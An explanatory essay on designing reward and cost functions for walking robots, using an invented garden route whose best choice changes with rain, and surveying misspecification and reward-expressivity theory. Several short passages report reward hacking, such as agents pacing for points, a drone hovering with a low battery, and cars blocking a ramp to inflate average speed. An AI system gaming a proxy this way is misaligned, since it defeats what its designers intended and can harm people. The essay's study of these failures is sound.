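# Specifying reward functions for robots: why the reward is hard to write down and how terrain trade-offs change with weather

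## Reward functions and a robot choosing between grass and pebbles

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each situation a robot can be in, or to each path it can take. The robot's software looks for behaviour that makes the total of those numbers as large as possible. Engineers don't have to write down every movement. They state what counts as good, and a search or a learning algorithm works out how to achieve it. But they have to state in numbers how much each thing matters against every other thing, and few people can say, for example, how many metres of extra walking would be as bad as one fall. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, describe the designer's job as turning intuition into a numerical description. They add that designers often have to keep revising the reward function, because a change that corrects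 the robot's behaviour in one environment breaks it in another.

### The parts of the problem

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which Murphy (2024) describes, along with its many variants, in *Reinforcement Learning*. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot stands, how its legs are placed, and perhaps whether the ground is wet. An action is something the robot can do next, such as take a step forward. The dynamics are the probabilities of each next state, given the present state and action. For example, a step on wet grass might have a one-in-fifty chance of ending in a slip. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

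Designers often discount a reward by a factor slightly below 1 for each step the robot takes to reach it. In Murphy's example, the factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if the robot reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. A designer who writes nothing about speed may therefore still give the robot a slight preference for short routes.

Control engineers describe the same setup with costs, which are negative rewards, so a path with a lower total cost has a higher total reward.

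Most of the work on robots and terrain writes the reward of a path in a linear form. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, a paper about inferring what a designer meant from the reward the designer wrote, use it too:

reward of a path = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is a feature, a measurable property of the path such as the number of metres walked on grass, and each w is a weight that sets how much one unit of that feature counts.

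### Planning a route and training a policy

To plan a route, the software divides the robot's surroundings into cells and gives each cell a terrain cost, producing a cost map. Dijkstra's algorithm starts at the robot's cell and records the lowest-cost route found so far to every other cell. It repeatedly selects the unprocessed cell with the lowest total cost, adds the cost of moving to each neighbour, and updates that neighbour's record if the new total is lower. When it selects the goal, the recorded route to the goal is the one with the lowest cost. A* search works the same way but adds an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal, so it spends less time on cells that lead away from it.

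Both searches are in everyday use. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is a widely used collection of open robot software, and its *nav2_navfn_planner* can run either search on a weighted cost map. Macenski, Booker and colleagues (2024) report in *Cost-Aware Kinematically Feasible Planning* that their family of A* planners, which also suits legged machines, runs on thousands of robots.

Someone still has to choose the weights. The default settings of ROS's *nav2_theta_star_planner* give path length a weight of 1.0 and the cost of a cell, which reflects closeness to obstacles, a weight of 2.0. *LEAP* (2026), a navigation system for a four-legged robot, gives each metre a cost of 1, plus 0.5 times the square of the slope in the direction of travel, plus 10 times the square of any shortfall below 0.575 metres of clearance from ground the robot cannot cross. A metre straight up a 45-degree slope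 therefore has the same cost as 1.5 flat metres, and a metre along the edge of a drop has a cost of about 4.3. On flat ground far from hazards, only the base cost of 1 remains, so the lowest-cost path is the shortest. Neither rule has a term for grass, whether wet or dry.

Changing a single weight can change the route. In *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (2026), a higher penalty for uncertain terrain shifted the planner from short, risky paths to longer, cautious ones. Another cost map in the same tests penalized roughness instead, and the planner avoided rough ground that the robot could walk on. No weight would have fully fixed this, because roughness was the wrong feature to penalize.

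Planning methods suit problems whose dynamics the designer knows and can compute with, but Murphy argues for reinforcement learning because the dynamics are typically unknown or too complicated. During training, the robot, or more often a simulated copy of it, tries actions and receives a reward after each one, and an algorithm adjusts the policy towards actions that led to higher total reward. After training, the robot follows the policy without using the reward. If the owner changes the penalty for a terrain, a planner can recompute the route at once, but a trained policy usually needs more training unless its designers made the penalty one of its inputs.

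*High-speed control and navigation for quadrupedal robots on complex and discrete terrain* (2025) lists a set of training rewards and a separate set of planning costs for one robot. The training reward has a coefficient of −0.03 on foot slip and −0.000025 on motor torque. The torque term can still outweigh the slip term because the formula cubes the torque.

A robot rewarded only at the goal learns almost nothing at first, so designers add smaller rewards along the way, but these can change which behaviour scores best. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) relies on a 1999 proof that one type of added reward doesn't change this. The designer gives every state a score, and the robot's reward at each step includes the discounted score of the new state minus the score of the old one. Without discounting, these additions add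 up to the end state's score minus the starting state's score, so their total is the same for every path between those two states.

### Twenty metres of grass or thirty of pebbles

In the running example, which is invented, a walking robot has to get from a shed to a gate by crossing 20 metres of grass or going round on 30 metres of pebbles. The reward function has two features, metres on grass and metres on pebbles, with weights −g and −p, where g and p are the penalties per metre. The grass path therefore has a reward of −20g and the pebble path −30p. The robot takes the grass exactly when 20g is less than 30p, which is when g/p is below 1.5.

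| g | p | g/p | Cost of grass path | Cost of pebble path | Route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 30 | grass |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 24 | 30 | grass |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 40 | 30 | pebbles |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 80 | 60 | pebbles |
| 4 | 3 | 1.33 | 80 | 90 | grass |

Doubling both costs doesn't change the route, but adding the same amount to both can. With grass at 2 per metre and pebbles at 1, the robot takes the pebbles. At 4 and 3 it takes the grass, although the difference is still 1. Knowing that the owner prefers the robot on pebbles is therefore not enough. Mao, Warnell and colleagues (2025), in *Terrain Costmap Generation via Scaled Preference Conditioning*, make this point about cost maps in general. A map has to rank the terrains correctly, but the strength of each preference also affects the route. An earlier system that used only the ranking often rated good routes as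 poor because they crossed mildly disliked ground, even where crossing it saved distance.

On dry days, the owner wants the robot on the grass, which is quick and does no harm. In rain, the robot slips and its feet tear the lawn, so the owner wants it on the pebbles. The dry-day behaviour needs g/p below 1.5 and the wet-day behaviour needs it above 1.5, so no single ratio gives both. The figure g combines time, falls and lawn damage, and rain does not affect them equally. An owner who tunes the numbers on a dry day might settle on a ratio of 1.2 and see no problem until it rains. Ratner and colleagues similarly worry that someone who designs a self-driving car's reward in clear weather may forget that the car should slow down on a wet road.

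### The reward as written and the reward as meant

The numbers the owner typed in are the proxy reward. The intended reward, which many papers call the true reward, would capture what the owner wants in every situation, including rain. Nobody has written it down. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) write in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that, outside a constructed test, it is defined only implicitly by the behaviour the designer wants.

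Misspecification is a difference between the proxy and the intended reward that changes behaviour. If the right dry-day ratio is 1.2 and the owner writes 1.4, both ratios send the robot across the grass, so the error is harmless in this garden. But if the pebble path were shortened to 26 metres, the threshold would fall to 1.3, and the owner's ratio would wrongly send the robot over the pebbles. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) states this condition in terms of ranking, calling a proxy misspecified when it fails to preserve the order in which the true reward ranks outcomes.

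Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort such errors into three kinds, all of which can occur in the garden. In misweighting, the owner gives the right features the wrong weights. In an ontological error, the owner measures the wrong quantity for the right idea, such as metres walked instead of time taken. In a scope error, the owner measures the right quantity over too small a range, such as counting falls only near the house.

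Reward hacking is scoring highly on the proxy in a way the designer did not want. Suppose the owner gives the robot one point per metre of pebbles instead of penalising grass. The best-scoring robot walks up and down the pebbles and never gets to the gate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone that earns a coverage reward by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reserve "reward hacking" for exploits like these and call harm from something the designer forgot to consider a "negative side effect", while the 2026 survey's formal definition covers any case where optimising the proxy lowers true performance.

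### Three faults that look alike

If the robot crosses grass in the rain and falls, the reward may be wrong because its ratio between grass and pebbles was set for a dry day. The robot could also fall with a correct reward if the camera software labels wet grass as pebbles, or if the dynamics model still predicts dry-day footing. If the reward, the camera software and the dynamics model are all correct, the planner or the training may have failed to find the best behaviour.

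Mao and colleagues isolated the effect of faulty perception. They gave image classifiers the exact cost of every terrain class, so wrong preferences could not explain bad routes, and compared the resulting routes with the best ones. In a test area where the terrain looked typical, one classifier's routes cost on average about 13 units more than the best route. In another area, where the ground did not look the way its label suggests (vegetation that is not green, for instance), its routes cost about 302 units more on average.

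Optimisation can also fail. The robot may never discover the pebble path during training, or it may learn a policy that behaves well in training for the wrong reason and then fails in a new environment. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) stresses that the second failure can happen "even if the reward function is perfectly specified".

At least in a garden this small, we can calculate why the robot wrongly crossed the grass. We first add up the penalties the reward function gives each path, using the true facts about the ground. If the grass has the lower total, the reward function is wrong. If the pebbles do, we repeat the calculation with the robot's own map and predictions. If the grass now has the lower total, the map or the predictions are wrong. If the pebbles have the lower total both times, the search or the training failed.

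Whether an error lies in the reward or the model depends on how the designer divided the work between them. If the reward penalizes falls and a separate model predicts them, ignoring the rain is an error in the model. If the designer included the chance of falling in g, ignoring the rain makes the reward wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a robot whose reward relies on a classifier trained for grass and dirt. When the robot meets lava, the classifier returns a meaningless label, and the robot may drive in. They count this as a misspecified reward because the designer defined the reward through the classifier. An engineer who had bought the classifier separately would probably call it a perception failure, and both descriptions seem fair.

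Misdiagnosing a failure can make it worse. Pan and colleagues trained agents of varying power on nine faulty proxies in simulated tasks, and in five of them the true reward dropped as the agents became more powerful. One proxy rewarded high average speed instead of short commutes on a highway where cars merge from a ramp. Self-driving cars controlled by smaller neural networks merged, but larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which raised the average speed by keeping the main road moving but left the car's passengers stuck. A better optimiser can fix an optimisation fault, but here the fault was in the reward, so better optimisation made the outcome worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on failure modes of AI, therefore recommends checking whether a failure came from specification, learning, execution or their interaction before blaming the objective.

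### Where the evidence gets its intended reward

To show that a reward is wrong, an investigator has to compare it with some version of the intended reward, and kinds of evidence differ mostly in where that version comes from. In a proof, the investigator assumes an intended reward and can establish what any reward of a given form can express, for every garden that meets the assumptions. Measurements of slips, energy and walking time don't require an intended reward. They can establish the dynamics for one robot on one type of ground, but not how much the owner minds a torn lawn.

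In simulations, the experimenter writes both the reward given to the agent and the reward that represents the intended goal. Leike and colleagues hide the second reward from the agent and use it to score the agent's behaviour afterwards. The cleaning gridworld study deliberately makes the two rewards differ to measure the gap exactly. These simulations therefore test only gaps that somebody has already thought of. Measuring the gap is harder in experiments on people who write rewards, because experimenters can't directly observe what participants want. Ratner and colleagues avoided this problem by showing participants the path that a known reward produces and asking them to write a reward that matches it. This measures how hard it is to put a goal into numbers, but not how hard it is to know one's goal.

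Field trials can show whether a method works with real mud and real cameras. However, a person usually judges the route, and errors in the reward, perception and planning are hard to separate. Records from deployed robots can show which failures happen outside the laboratory, but they seldom include enough detail to recalculate a route's total reward using the actual ground conditions.

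## Why fixed terrain weights fail when the weather changes

In the garden example, the grass penalty g stood for time, falls and lawn damage all at once. The owner cares about these outcomes rather than distance on grass itself, and a terrain penalty summarises the likely outcomes for the conditions its author had in mind. If rain changes those outcomes, the penalty is out of date, even though the owner minds a fall as much as before.

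Published terrain costs are also summaries of this kind. Eder, Prinz and colleagues (2023), in *Traversability analysis for off-road environments using locomotion experiments and earth observation data*, drove four robots around an Austrian military training ground. They calculated each terrain's cost from the robot's speed (weight 1.0) and smoothness of motion (weight 0.5) on it, and note that a robot carrying delicate goods would need different weights. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation*, give rollover risk a weight of 0.8 and travel time and energy 0.1 each. Neither formula has a term for damage to the ground.

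### What a metre of grass costs

Suppose one unit of cost is the time the robot needs for a metre of grass, and a fall costs 200 units. The owner would then accept 2 units of extra walking to avoid a one-in-a-hundred chance of a fall. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, recommend checking penalties through such points of indifference and comparing the implied risk with the risk people find acceptable. With invented but plausible figures for the rest, the costs per metre are:

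| Ground | Time | Falls | Lawn damage | Cost per metre | Cost of route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry grass | 1.0 | 0.001 × 200 = 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 26 |
| Dry pebbles | 1.2 | 0.001 × 200 = 0.2 | 0 | 1.4 | 42 |
| Wet grass | 1.0 | 0.005 × 200 = 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 52 |
| Wet pebbles | 1.2 | 0.0015 × 200 = 0.3 | 0 | 1.5 | 45 |

The robot should take the grass in dry weather and the pebbles in wet weather. The penalty per metre on grass is 0.93 times the penalty on pebbles when it is dry and 1.73 times when it is wet, and the better route changes at 1.5.

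On a dry day, the grass path's penalty is 16 units lower than the pebble path's. Rain adds 3 units to the pebble path's penalty, so it has to add more than 19 to the grass path's before the robot should switch to the pebbles. Falls add 16 units and lawn damage adds 10, so it takes both to justify switching.

Better physical predictions therefore don't solve the problem. If engineers gave the robot perfect predictions of walking time and falls in all weathers but left lawn damage out of the reward, the penalty for wet grass would be 2.0 per metre, or 40 for the path, against 45 for the pebbles, and the robot would cross the wet lawn. More data on slipping wouldn't change its choice, because its predictions would already be right.

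Much of the missing damage is hard for a robot to notice. Harivandi (2002) warns in the University of California guide *Turfgrass Traffic and Compaction* that traffic on wet soil tears plants and greatly increases damage to their crowns and upper roots. It can also compact the soil, which restricts growth and may eventually kill the grass. A robot's motion sensors would register a slip at once, but not a bare patch that appears weeks later.

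Once the outcomes are separate, the owner's numbers don't have to be very exact. If the other figures stay the same, any fall penalty above about 73 units gives the right route in both weathers, and so does any wet-lawn damage figure above 0.25 per metre.

### Averaging over the year

If the owner averages each terrain's penalty over wet and dry days, the robot still takes the same path in all weather. If it rains one day in four, grass has a mean penalty of 1.625 per metre and pebbles 1.425. The total is 32.5 for the grass path and 42.75 for the longer pebble path, so the robot takes the grass every day. Each wet trip then has a penalty of 52, which is 7 more than the 45 it would have had on the pebbles. If it rains on more than about 70 per cent of days, the average favours the pebbles instead, and the penalty for each dry trip is 16 higher than it would have been on the grass.

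The average correctly gives the best single route for a robot that can't tell what the weather is. But no single route suits both kinds of day, so a longer weather record would make the average more precise without solving this problem.

Researchers call a condition such as the weather a context. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) uses a contextual Markov decision process, in which each context has its own dynamics and reward. In *Contextualize Me*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) prove that a policy that is best in every context is guaranteed to exist only if the policy can take the context as an input. Their argument is that if the best action in some state differs between two contexts, as it does where the garden paths divide, a policy that takes only the state as an input must choose the same action in both, so it is wrong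 in at least one.

In practice, this matters more in some tasks than in others. Benjamins and colleagues trained an agent to balance poles of 64 different lengths on a moving cart, without telling it the length. It finished around 40 per cent fewer episodes than agents that each specialised in one length. Giving the agent the context clearly helped in a simulated walking task with changing viscosity, but it made no meaningful difference in a pendulum task. The theorem allows for this because an agent may be able to work out the context from what it already observes, as a garden robot can when it sees water on the grass.

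However, 99 per cent of the 145 context features in their benchmark collection affect the dynamics, and only 4 per cent affect the reward. Results on it are therefore good evidence about friction and gravity, but they show little about owners whose preferences change from day to day.

### Dynamics, preferences and sensors

*Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), a survey, lists four things a context can change: the starting state, the dynamics, the reward and the observations. In the garden, rain mainly changes the last three.

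Weather's effect on the dynamics is the easiest to measure. Cenek, Jamieson and McLarin (2016), in *Frictional Characteristics of Roadside Grass Types*, had a police driver lock the wheels of a car at about 40 km/h on strips of New Zealand farmland. On long rye-grass, the coefficient of friction fell from 0.36 when dry to 0.21 when wet, and the stopping distance grew from 17 to 30 metres. Dry rye-grass had about as much grip as gravel, which fits the equal dry-day fall rates in the example. But dry white clover, at 0.21, was as slippery as wet rye-grass, so the grip of "dry grass" also depends on which plants are growing there.

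The car's figures also don't carry over to a walking robot. When Cenek and colleagues slowly dragged a 15-kilogram piece of tyre over the long rye-grass, they measured friction coefficients of 0.77 dry and 0.59 wet, compared with 0.42 and 0.38 for the car sliding at a similar speed. The lighter load gripped better than the car but lost more of its grip in the wet.

Rain can also change the owner's priorities. Suppose the robot carries parcels that get soaked in the rain, so time outdoors counts double. The ground is as slippery as before, but the penalty per metre is now 3.6 on wet grass and 2.7 on wet pebbles. The grass route totals 72 and the pebble route 81, so the robot should go back to the grass. Measuring slip could not have revealed this change. The lawn figure in the table is also ambiguous. It might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 because feet do six times as much damage to soft ground, or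 because the owner dislikes muddy footprints more than flattened grass.

Rain can separately affect the robot's sensors. *TravSUITE* (2026), a paper on off-road navigation, lists sensor noise and blocked views among the causes of bad maps, and raindrops on a lens can produce both. If the camera software mistakes a wet lawn for a dry one, the planner calculates the grass path's cost as 26 instead of 52. Such errors are most likely on the days when the difference between wet and dry grass matters.

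### What the repairs demand

The most direct fix is to write a separate cost table for each type of weather. Ratner (2018) suggested something close to this in *Cost Function Design for Planning in Robotic Systems*, presented at a workshop on NASA science missions. The suggestion was to write a cost function for each of a diverse set of environments with different terrain and weather. In the full method, Ratner and colleagues then infer one common reward from these separate functions.

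In the garden, that last step fails if the only features are metres of grass and metres of pebbles, because no single ratio of their weights suits both wet and dry days. If the features distinguish wet grass from dry grass, one reward can work for both. Keeping the tables separate also avoids the conflict, but then the robot has to identify which table applies, and somebody has to write another one for frost.

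Another fix is to include the weather in the features. This requires an interaction feature, which multiplies two others, such as metres of grass times wetness. With wetness running from 0 to 1, the penalty per metre is 1.3 + 1.3 × wetness for grass and 1.4 + 0.1 × wetness for pebbles. A plain rain feature that added the same penalty to every metre would make things worse, because the longer pebble path would accumulate more of it and the grass would look even better by comparison.

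The formula uses the same four numbers as two separate tables, but it also covers a damp lawn. Under the formula, a half-wet lawn is half as bad as a soaked one. That may be wrong, since footing could stay firm up to some level of moisture and then deteriorate quickly. Knox and colleagues describe a similar choice for self-driving cars, whose passengers and neighbours want different things in different regions. Designers can write a separate reward function for each region, or write one and include the region in what the car observes.

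A more thorough fix is to drop terrain costs, reward only the final outcomes, and let the robot learn how each terrain affects them. Knox and colleagues favour this approach in general: "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." Of the 19 papers they reviewed on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, 13 also rewarded ways of driving that usually lead to good outcomes. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

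In the garden, the owner would set three weights, for time, falls and lawn damage, and keep them the same in all weather. The owner would also have to remove the old terrain weights, or the robot would count falls twice.

The robot then depends on accurate predictions, and falls are so rare that it learns to predict them slowly. At 0.0015 falls per metre, a robot has to walk about 6.7 kilometres on wet pebbles to fall ten times. That is 222 trips, which would take nearly two and a half years at one trip a day with rain one day in four. Even then, ten falls would give only a rough estimate of the fall rate.

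Designers therefore tend to have the system learn something the robot can measure at every step. *EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023), a navigation system for wheeled and four-legged robots, uses traction, the ratio of the speed a robot achieves to the speed it commands. Wet ground lowers this ratio. Because the planner minimises the time to the goal, it takes account of how much slippery ground slows the robot, and nobody has to set a penalty for mud. In the garden, though, a robot that minimised only travel time would ignore damage to the lawn and leave the grass only if its traction there fell below 0.56 while it kept its normal speed on the pebbles.

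Hand-set penalties were still useful in tests by Cai and colleagues. In the hardest simulated world, 70 per cent of the central zone was vegetation that could trap the robot. A planner that ignored slip but put a high fixed penalty on vegetation reached the goal most reliably, because it avoided all vegetation. Planners that used traction estimates could get there faster but failed more often. On real robots, the planner that used pessimistic traction estimates did best. Cai and colleagues suggest using penalties alongside learned traction where the designer knows something about the terrain.

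### How the numbers multiply

Two terrains and two weathers need four costs, which an owner could manage. Eder and colleagues divide their training ground into 17 land covers and 7 classes of slope. They remark that even experts find it difficult to put numbers on gravel roads against mowed grass, and that slope and weather make this harder. Their data do not vary the weather. If a designer added weather, speed and load to their classes, the table would grow like this:

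| Property added | Classes | Costs to set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land cover | 17 | 17 |
| Slope | 7 | 119 |
| Weather (dry, wet, snow) | 3 | 357 |
| Speed | 3 | 1,071 |
| Load | 2 | 2,142 |

One of the four robots, a wheeled Husky, collected enough data for only 55 of the 119 combinations of land cover and slope, although lakes and buildings account for some of the gaps. Eder and colleagues fill other gaps by interpolating between neighbouring slopes. This works because slopes have a natural order, but land covers have none, so it isn't obvious how to interpolate between wet ground and snow.

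A designer can reduce the numbers to specify from 2,142 to 332 by assuming that the properties interact only in pairs. This is safe only if a steep, wet lawn is no worse than one would predict from the separate effects of steepness and wetness on grass.

A smooth curve can also replace a row of the table. Zhao and colleagues use three numbers to describe how the cost of each patch of ground depends on speed: the highest cost, the speed at which it occurs, and how quickly the cost falls on either side. A vehicle can then treat a ditch as dangerous at moderate speed but passable at a crawl or fast enough to jump it. *DGT-Map* (2026) also makes the cost depend on the direction of travel and the vehicle.

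With a reward based on outcomes, the owner sets only three weights, but the robot still has to predict what will happen in these combinations, such as when it carries a load on steep, wet grass. It is better for the combinations to affect the predictions than the weights, because the robot can improve its predictions by walking, while preferences have to come from a person.

### Ground still soaked from yesterday

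So far the robot has known whether the grass was wet. Suppose it rained all night but stopped by morning. A robot that checks only whether it is raining uses the dry-weather penalties, takes the grass at a true penalty of 52, and loses 7 units. Its state is not Markov because it includes whether it is raining but not how wet the soil is.

The hidden part can matter a lot. *Determining Wheel Forces and Moments on Aircraft Landing Gear* reports that the rolling resistance of aircraft tyres on grass can vary by as much as a factor of ten, depending partly on soil moisture. Feet also sink into the ground, so moisture may affect them too, though not necessarily by the same amount.

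Wet surfaces and wet soil don't always occur together. A short shower on hard ground makes the grass slippery without softening the soil. The grass path then has a total penalty of 42, against 45 for the pebbles, so the robot should stay on the grass. After a day of sun, the surface may be dry while the soil is still soft. The penalties are then 36 for the grass and 42 for the pebbles, so the robot should still choose the grass. With these figures, the pebbles are worth the detour only when both the surface and the soil are wet, so a single "wet" or "dry" label is too coarse.

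A robot that can't tell whether the ground is soaked can choose its route using the odds. If the surface and the soil are either both soaked or both dry, the grass has the lower expected cost until the chance of soaked ground reaches about 70 per cent. At even odds, the expected cost of the grass is 39, while a robot that always knew the condition of the ground would average 35.5. Checking the ground first, perhaps by testing the edge of the lawn with one foot, is therefore worthwhile if it adds no more than 3.5 units, the time it takes to cross three and a half metres of grass.

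Cai and colleagues point out that two patches of ground can look identical to a robot's sensors but behave differently, and that more data of the same kind won't distinguish them. To be cautious, their planner uses the average of only the worst traction values, for example the worst 40 per cent. If the garden robot treated its costs the same way, it would switch to the pebbles once the chance of soaked ground passed about 28 per cent. The owner may or may not want that much caution, so the degree of caution is another number somebody has to choose.

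### Did the intended reward ever change?

A natural objection is that the intended reward never changed, because the owner still wants a quick trip, no falls and an undamaged lawn when it rains. On this view, the robot's description of the world left out too much, and the remedy is to enrich that description rather than write a new reward.

This is largely right for the example as it stands. A fall carries a penalty of 200 units in either weather, and the extra lawn damage may simply be more damage, with the same penalty for each torn patch. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) build a method on the same idea in *Context Matters*. When a stove heats up, a robot arm should keep further away from it. They argue that the person wants safety as much as before, but distance from the stove now matters more for safety. Their method keeps the weights fixed and learns to adjust each feature to the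 context by showing a person two situations and asking in which one the robot better respects that feature.

In simulations, the method needed up to 90% fewer questions about preferences than methods that learned the effect of context indirectly. This is encouraging, but the simulated people had preferences with exactly the structure the method assumes, and the advantage shrank when every feature depended on context.

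Twelve real people then taught the method how a utensil's sharpness and a stove's heat should affect a robot's distance from a person and from the stove. They rated the adjusted features as closer to their wishes than the unadjusted ones. Their preferences for distance from a person differed, with six broadly agreeing and the other six describing five variations. A richer description would therefore not have been enough, because someone still had to say how the added facts should change the features.

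The robot also needs data on the conditions that matter. In the simulations, stove heat and cup fullness were already among the 23 numbers that described the situation, and the method only had to work out which of them mattered. A garden robot without a measure of soil moisture can't learn how moisture should change its terrain weights. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues found that even with the right inputs, the method sometimes failed to learn when to ignore a feature completely, such as distance from a stove that is off.

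The parcels that get soaked are a harder case, because there the value of time doubled. A defender of the objection can keep the reward fixed by adding "the parcel is getting wet" to the state description. If the owner minds footprints more on the day before a wedding, the description can include the wedding too. This always works, because any reward that depends on context becomes a fixed reward once the context is part of the state. The objection is therefore hard to refute, but it gives the designer little guidance on which facts to add. For example, an owner who sets up the robot during a dry July has no particular reason to think of soil moisture.

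## What theory says a reward can express and what omissions cost

An owner can always repair a fixed reward by adding facts to the state description. This doesn't settle whether every goal has a suitable reward, or how much harm results from leaving a fact out. Theorists have proved results on both questions, but whether those results apply to a real garden depends mainly on whether it meets their assumptions.

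### Which preferences fit a single reward

The computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward the reward hypothesis, which is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences this is true of. They consider someone who compares prospects, where a prospect is a list of possible histories with their probabilities, such as a quick walk with a one-in-fifty chance of a fall. The hypothesis holds if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

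- Completeness: of any two prospects, the owner prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: an owner who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: an owner who prefers A to B also prefers a lottery between A and C to a lottery between B and C at the same odds.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
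- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already shown that the first four conditions are enough to give every prospect a score that matches the owner's preferences, but that score may depend on the whole history. The fifth condition lets a designer split the score into steps. The score of a history is then the reward for its first step plus a discount factor times the score of the rest. Each reward depends only on the latest observation and action, and is called a Markov reward.

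In the garden, continuity means that the owner would accept some chance of a fall to avoid the longer walk on the pebbles. The figure of 200 units per fall assumes this. Completeness is more demanding than it looks, because an owner may be unable to say how many torn patches of lawn are as bad as one fall. That owner is not indifferent between them, and no reward can represent the lack of an answer. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise points out that anyone who accepts the hypothesis has to give up goals whose parts can't be compared or put on a common scale.

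The theorem shows that a reward exists, but someone still has to find it. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that builds the reward from the owner's answers. It ranks every one-step history and a two-step version of each, then searches for the odds at which the owner considers each history as good as a gamble between the best and the worst. For the 2,142 combinations of land cover, slope, weather, speed and load counted earlier, the algorithm would have to find these odds for more than 4,000 histories.

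The preferences can also concern things that only the designer sees. The owner could lower the robot's reward weeks later for a bare patch its sensors missed, and the theorem would still apply. But a robot that plans its own route needs the reward value before it sets out.

### Tasks that need a memory

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of tasks that no Markov reward can express when the state description is fixed. One is "always move the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the robot's position.

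Paths over mixed ground can produce the same difficulty. Suppose a route has two stretches, each with a grass side and a pebble side. The owner doesn't mind which side the robot uses as long as it doesn't switch, because switching carries grit onto the lawn or mud onto the pebbles. On the first stretch, the robot earns a for grass and b for pebbles. On the second, it earns c for grass and d for pebbles. The good routes therefore earn a + c and b + d, and the bad ones earn a + d and b + c. Both pairs add up to a + b + c + d, so no choice of numbers can make both good routes earn more than both bad ones.

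The owner can solve this by including the terrain the robot last walked on in the state, so that the reward can penalise a switch. The owner could also use more than one reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards together can pick out any set of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Two rewards are enough here. One gives a point for grass on the first stretch and takes a point away for grass on the second, the other does the reverse, and the owner accepts only routes on which neither total is negative.

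Bowling and colleagues don't dispute such examples, but point out that the preferences in them break the fifth condition, because whether grass is better on the second stretch depends on what the robot did on the first.

Abel and colleagues estimated how common such tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, mostly in tiny worlds with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are a poor guide to what owners ask for, though, because the behaviours a person finds acceptable usually have something in common.

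Another of their results is relevant to weather. A task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. In their proof's example, the robot should take action 1 in place 1 and action 2 in place 2. In one environment, these actions bring the robot to place 1 and keep it there, so the designer should reward being in place 1. In the other, the actions have the opposite effects, so the designer should reward being in place 2. A designer who doesn't know which environment the robot will face can't tell which place to reward.

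The proof covers only rewards for being in a place. In this case, a reward for taking the right action in each place would work in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards for actions, but they don't prove it.

### Safety limits, risk and the way back

Some goals that are easy to state in words cannot be expressed as a single reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers designers who have several objectives, such as saving time and avoiding falls. It proves that one reward can reproduce the designer's ranking of policies only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the objectives.

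A weighted sum of trip time and falls can't express a safety limit. Suppose the owner wants the quickest trip with no more than 0.06 expected falls. On a wet day, the grass path has 0.1 expected falls and the pebble path 0.045, so the owner prefers the pebbles. If a coin flip decides whether the robot goes out at all, the expected falls halve to 0.05 and 0.0225. Both are within the limit, so the owner now prefers the grass because it is quicker. This reversal breaks the independence condition.

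The policy that meets this limit with the lowest average time randomly takes the grass on 27 per cent of wet trips. No single reward can make this mixture better than both pure routes, because its expected total reward always lies between theirs.

Risk causes a similar problem. Many people would prefer a sure reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists describe this by applying a curve to the total reward, so that each extra unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate proved that no other Markov reward can reproduce the curved total across all possible histories if the discount factor is at least 0.5. The right choice can depend on what has already happened. An owner who can live with one fall a month but not two wants the robot to be more careful after the first, but a reward based on position alone is the same before and after that fall.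 Adding the number of falls that month to the state would fix this.

Other instructions concern what the robot could do, such as "never go anywhere you can't get back from." If a robot can climb a grassy bank when the grass is dry but not when it is wet, the foot of the bank needs a penalty in rain and none in dry weather. Skalse and Abate proved that an instruction of this type has a suitable reward for any one set of dynamics but, trivial cases aside, no single reward that works for all of them. The designer would therefore have to work out in advance which places are traps in which weather, which is work that reinforcement learning is largely meant to spare them.

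How much these limits matter depends on what the reward has to do. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because learning algorithms seldom find the best policy and the designer cares which other policy they produce instead. If the reward only has to make one chosen deterministic policy the best, a suitable reward always exists.

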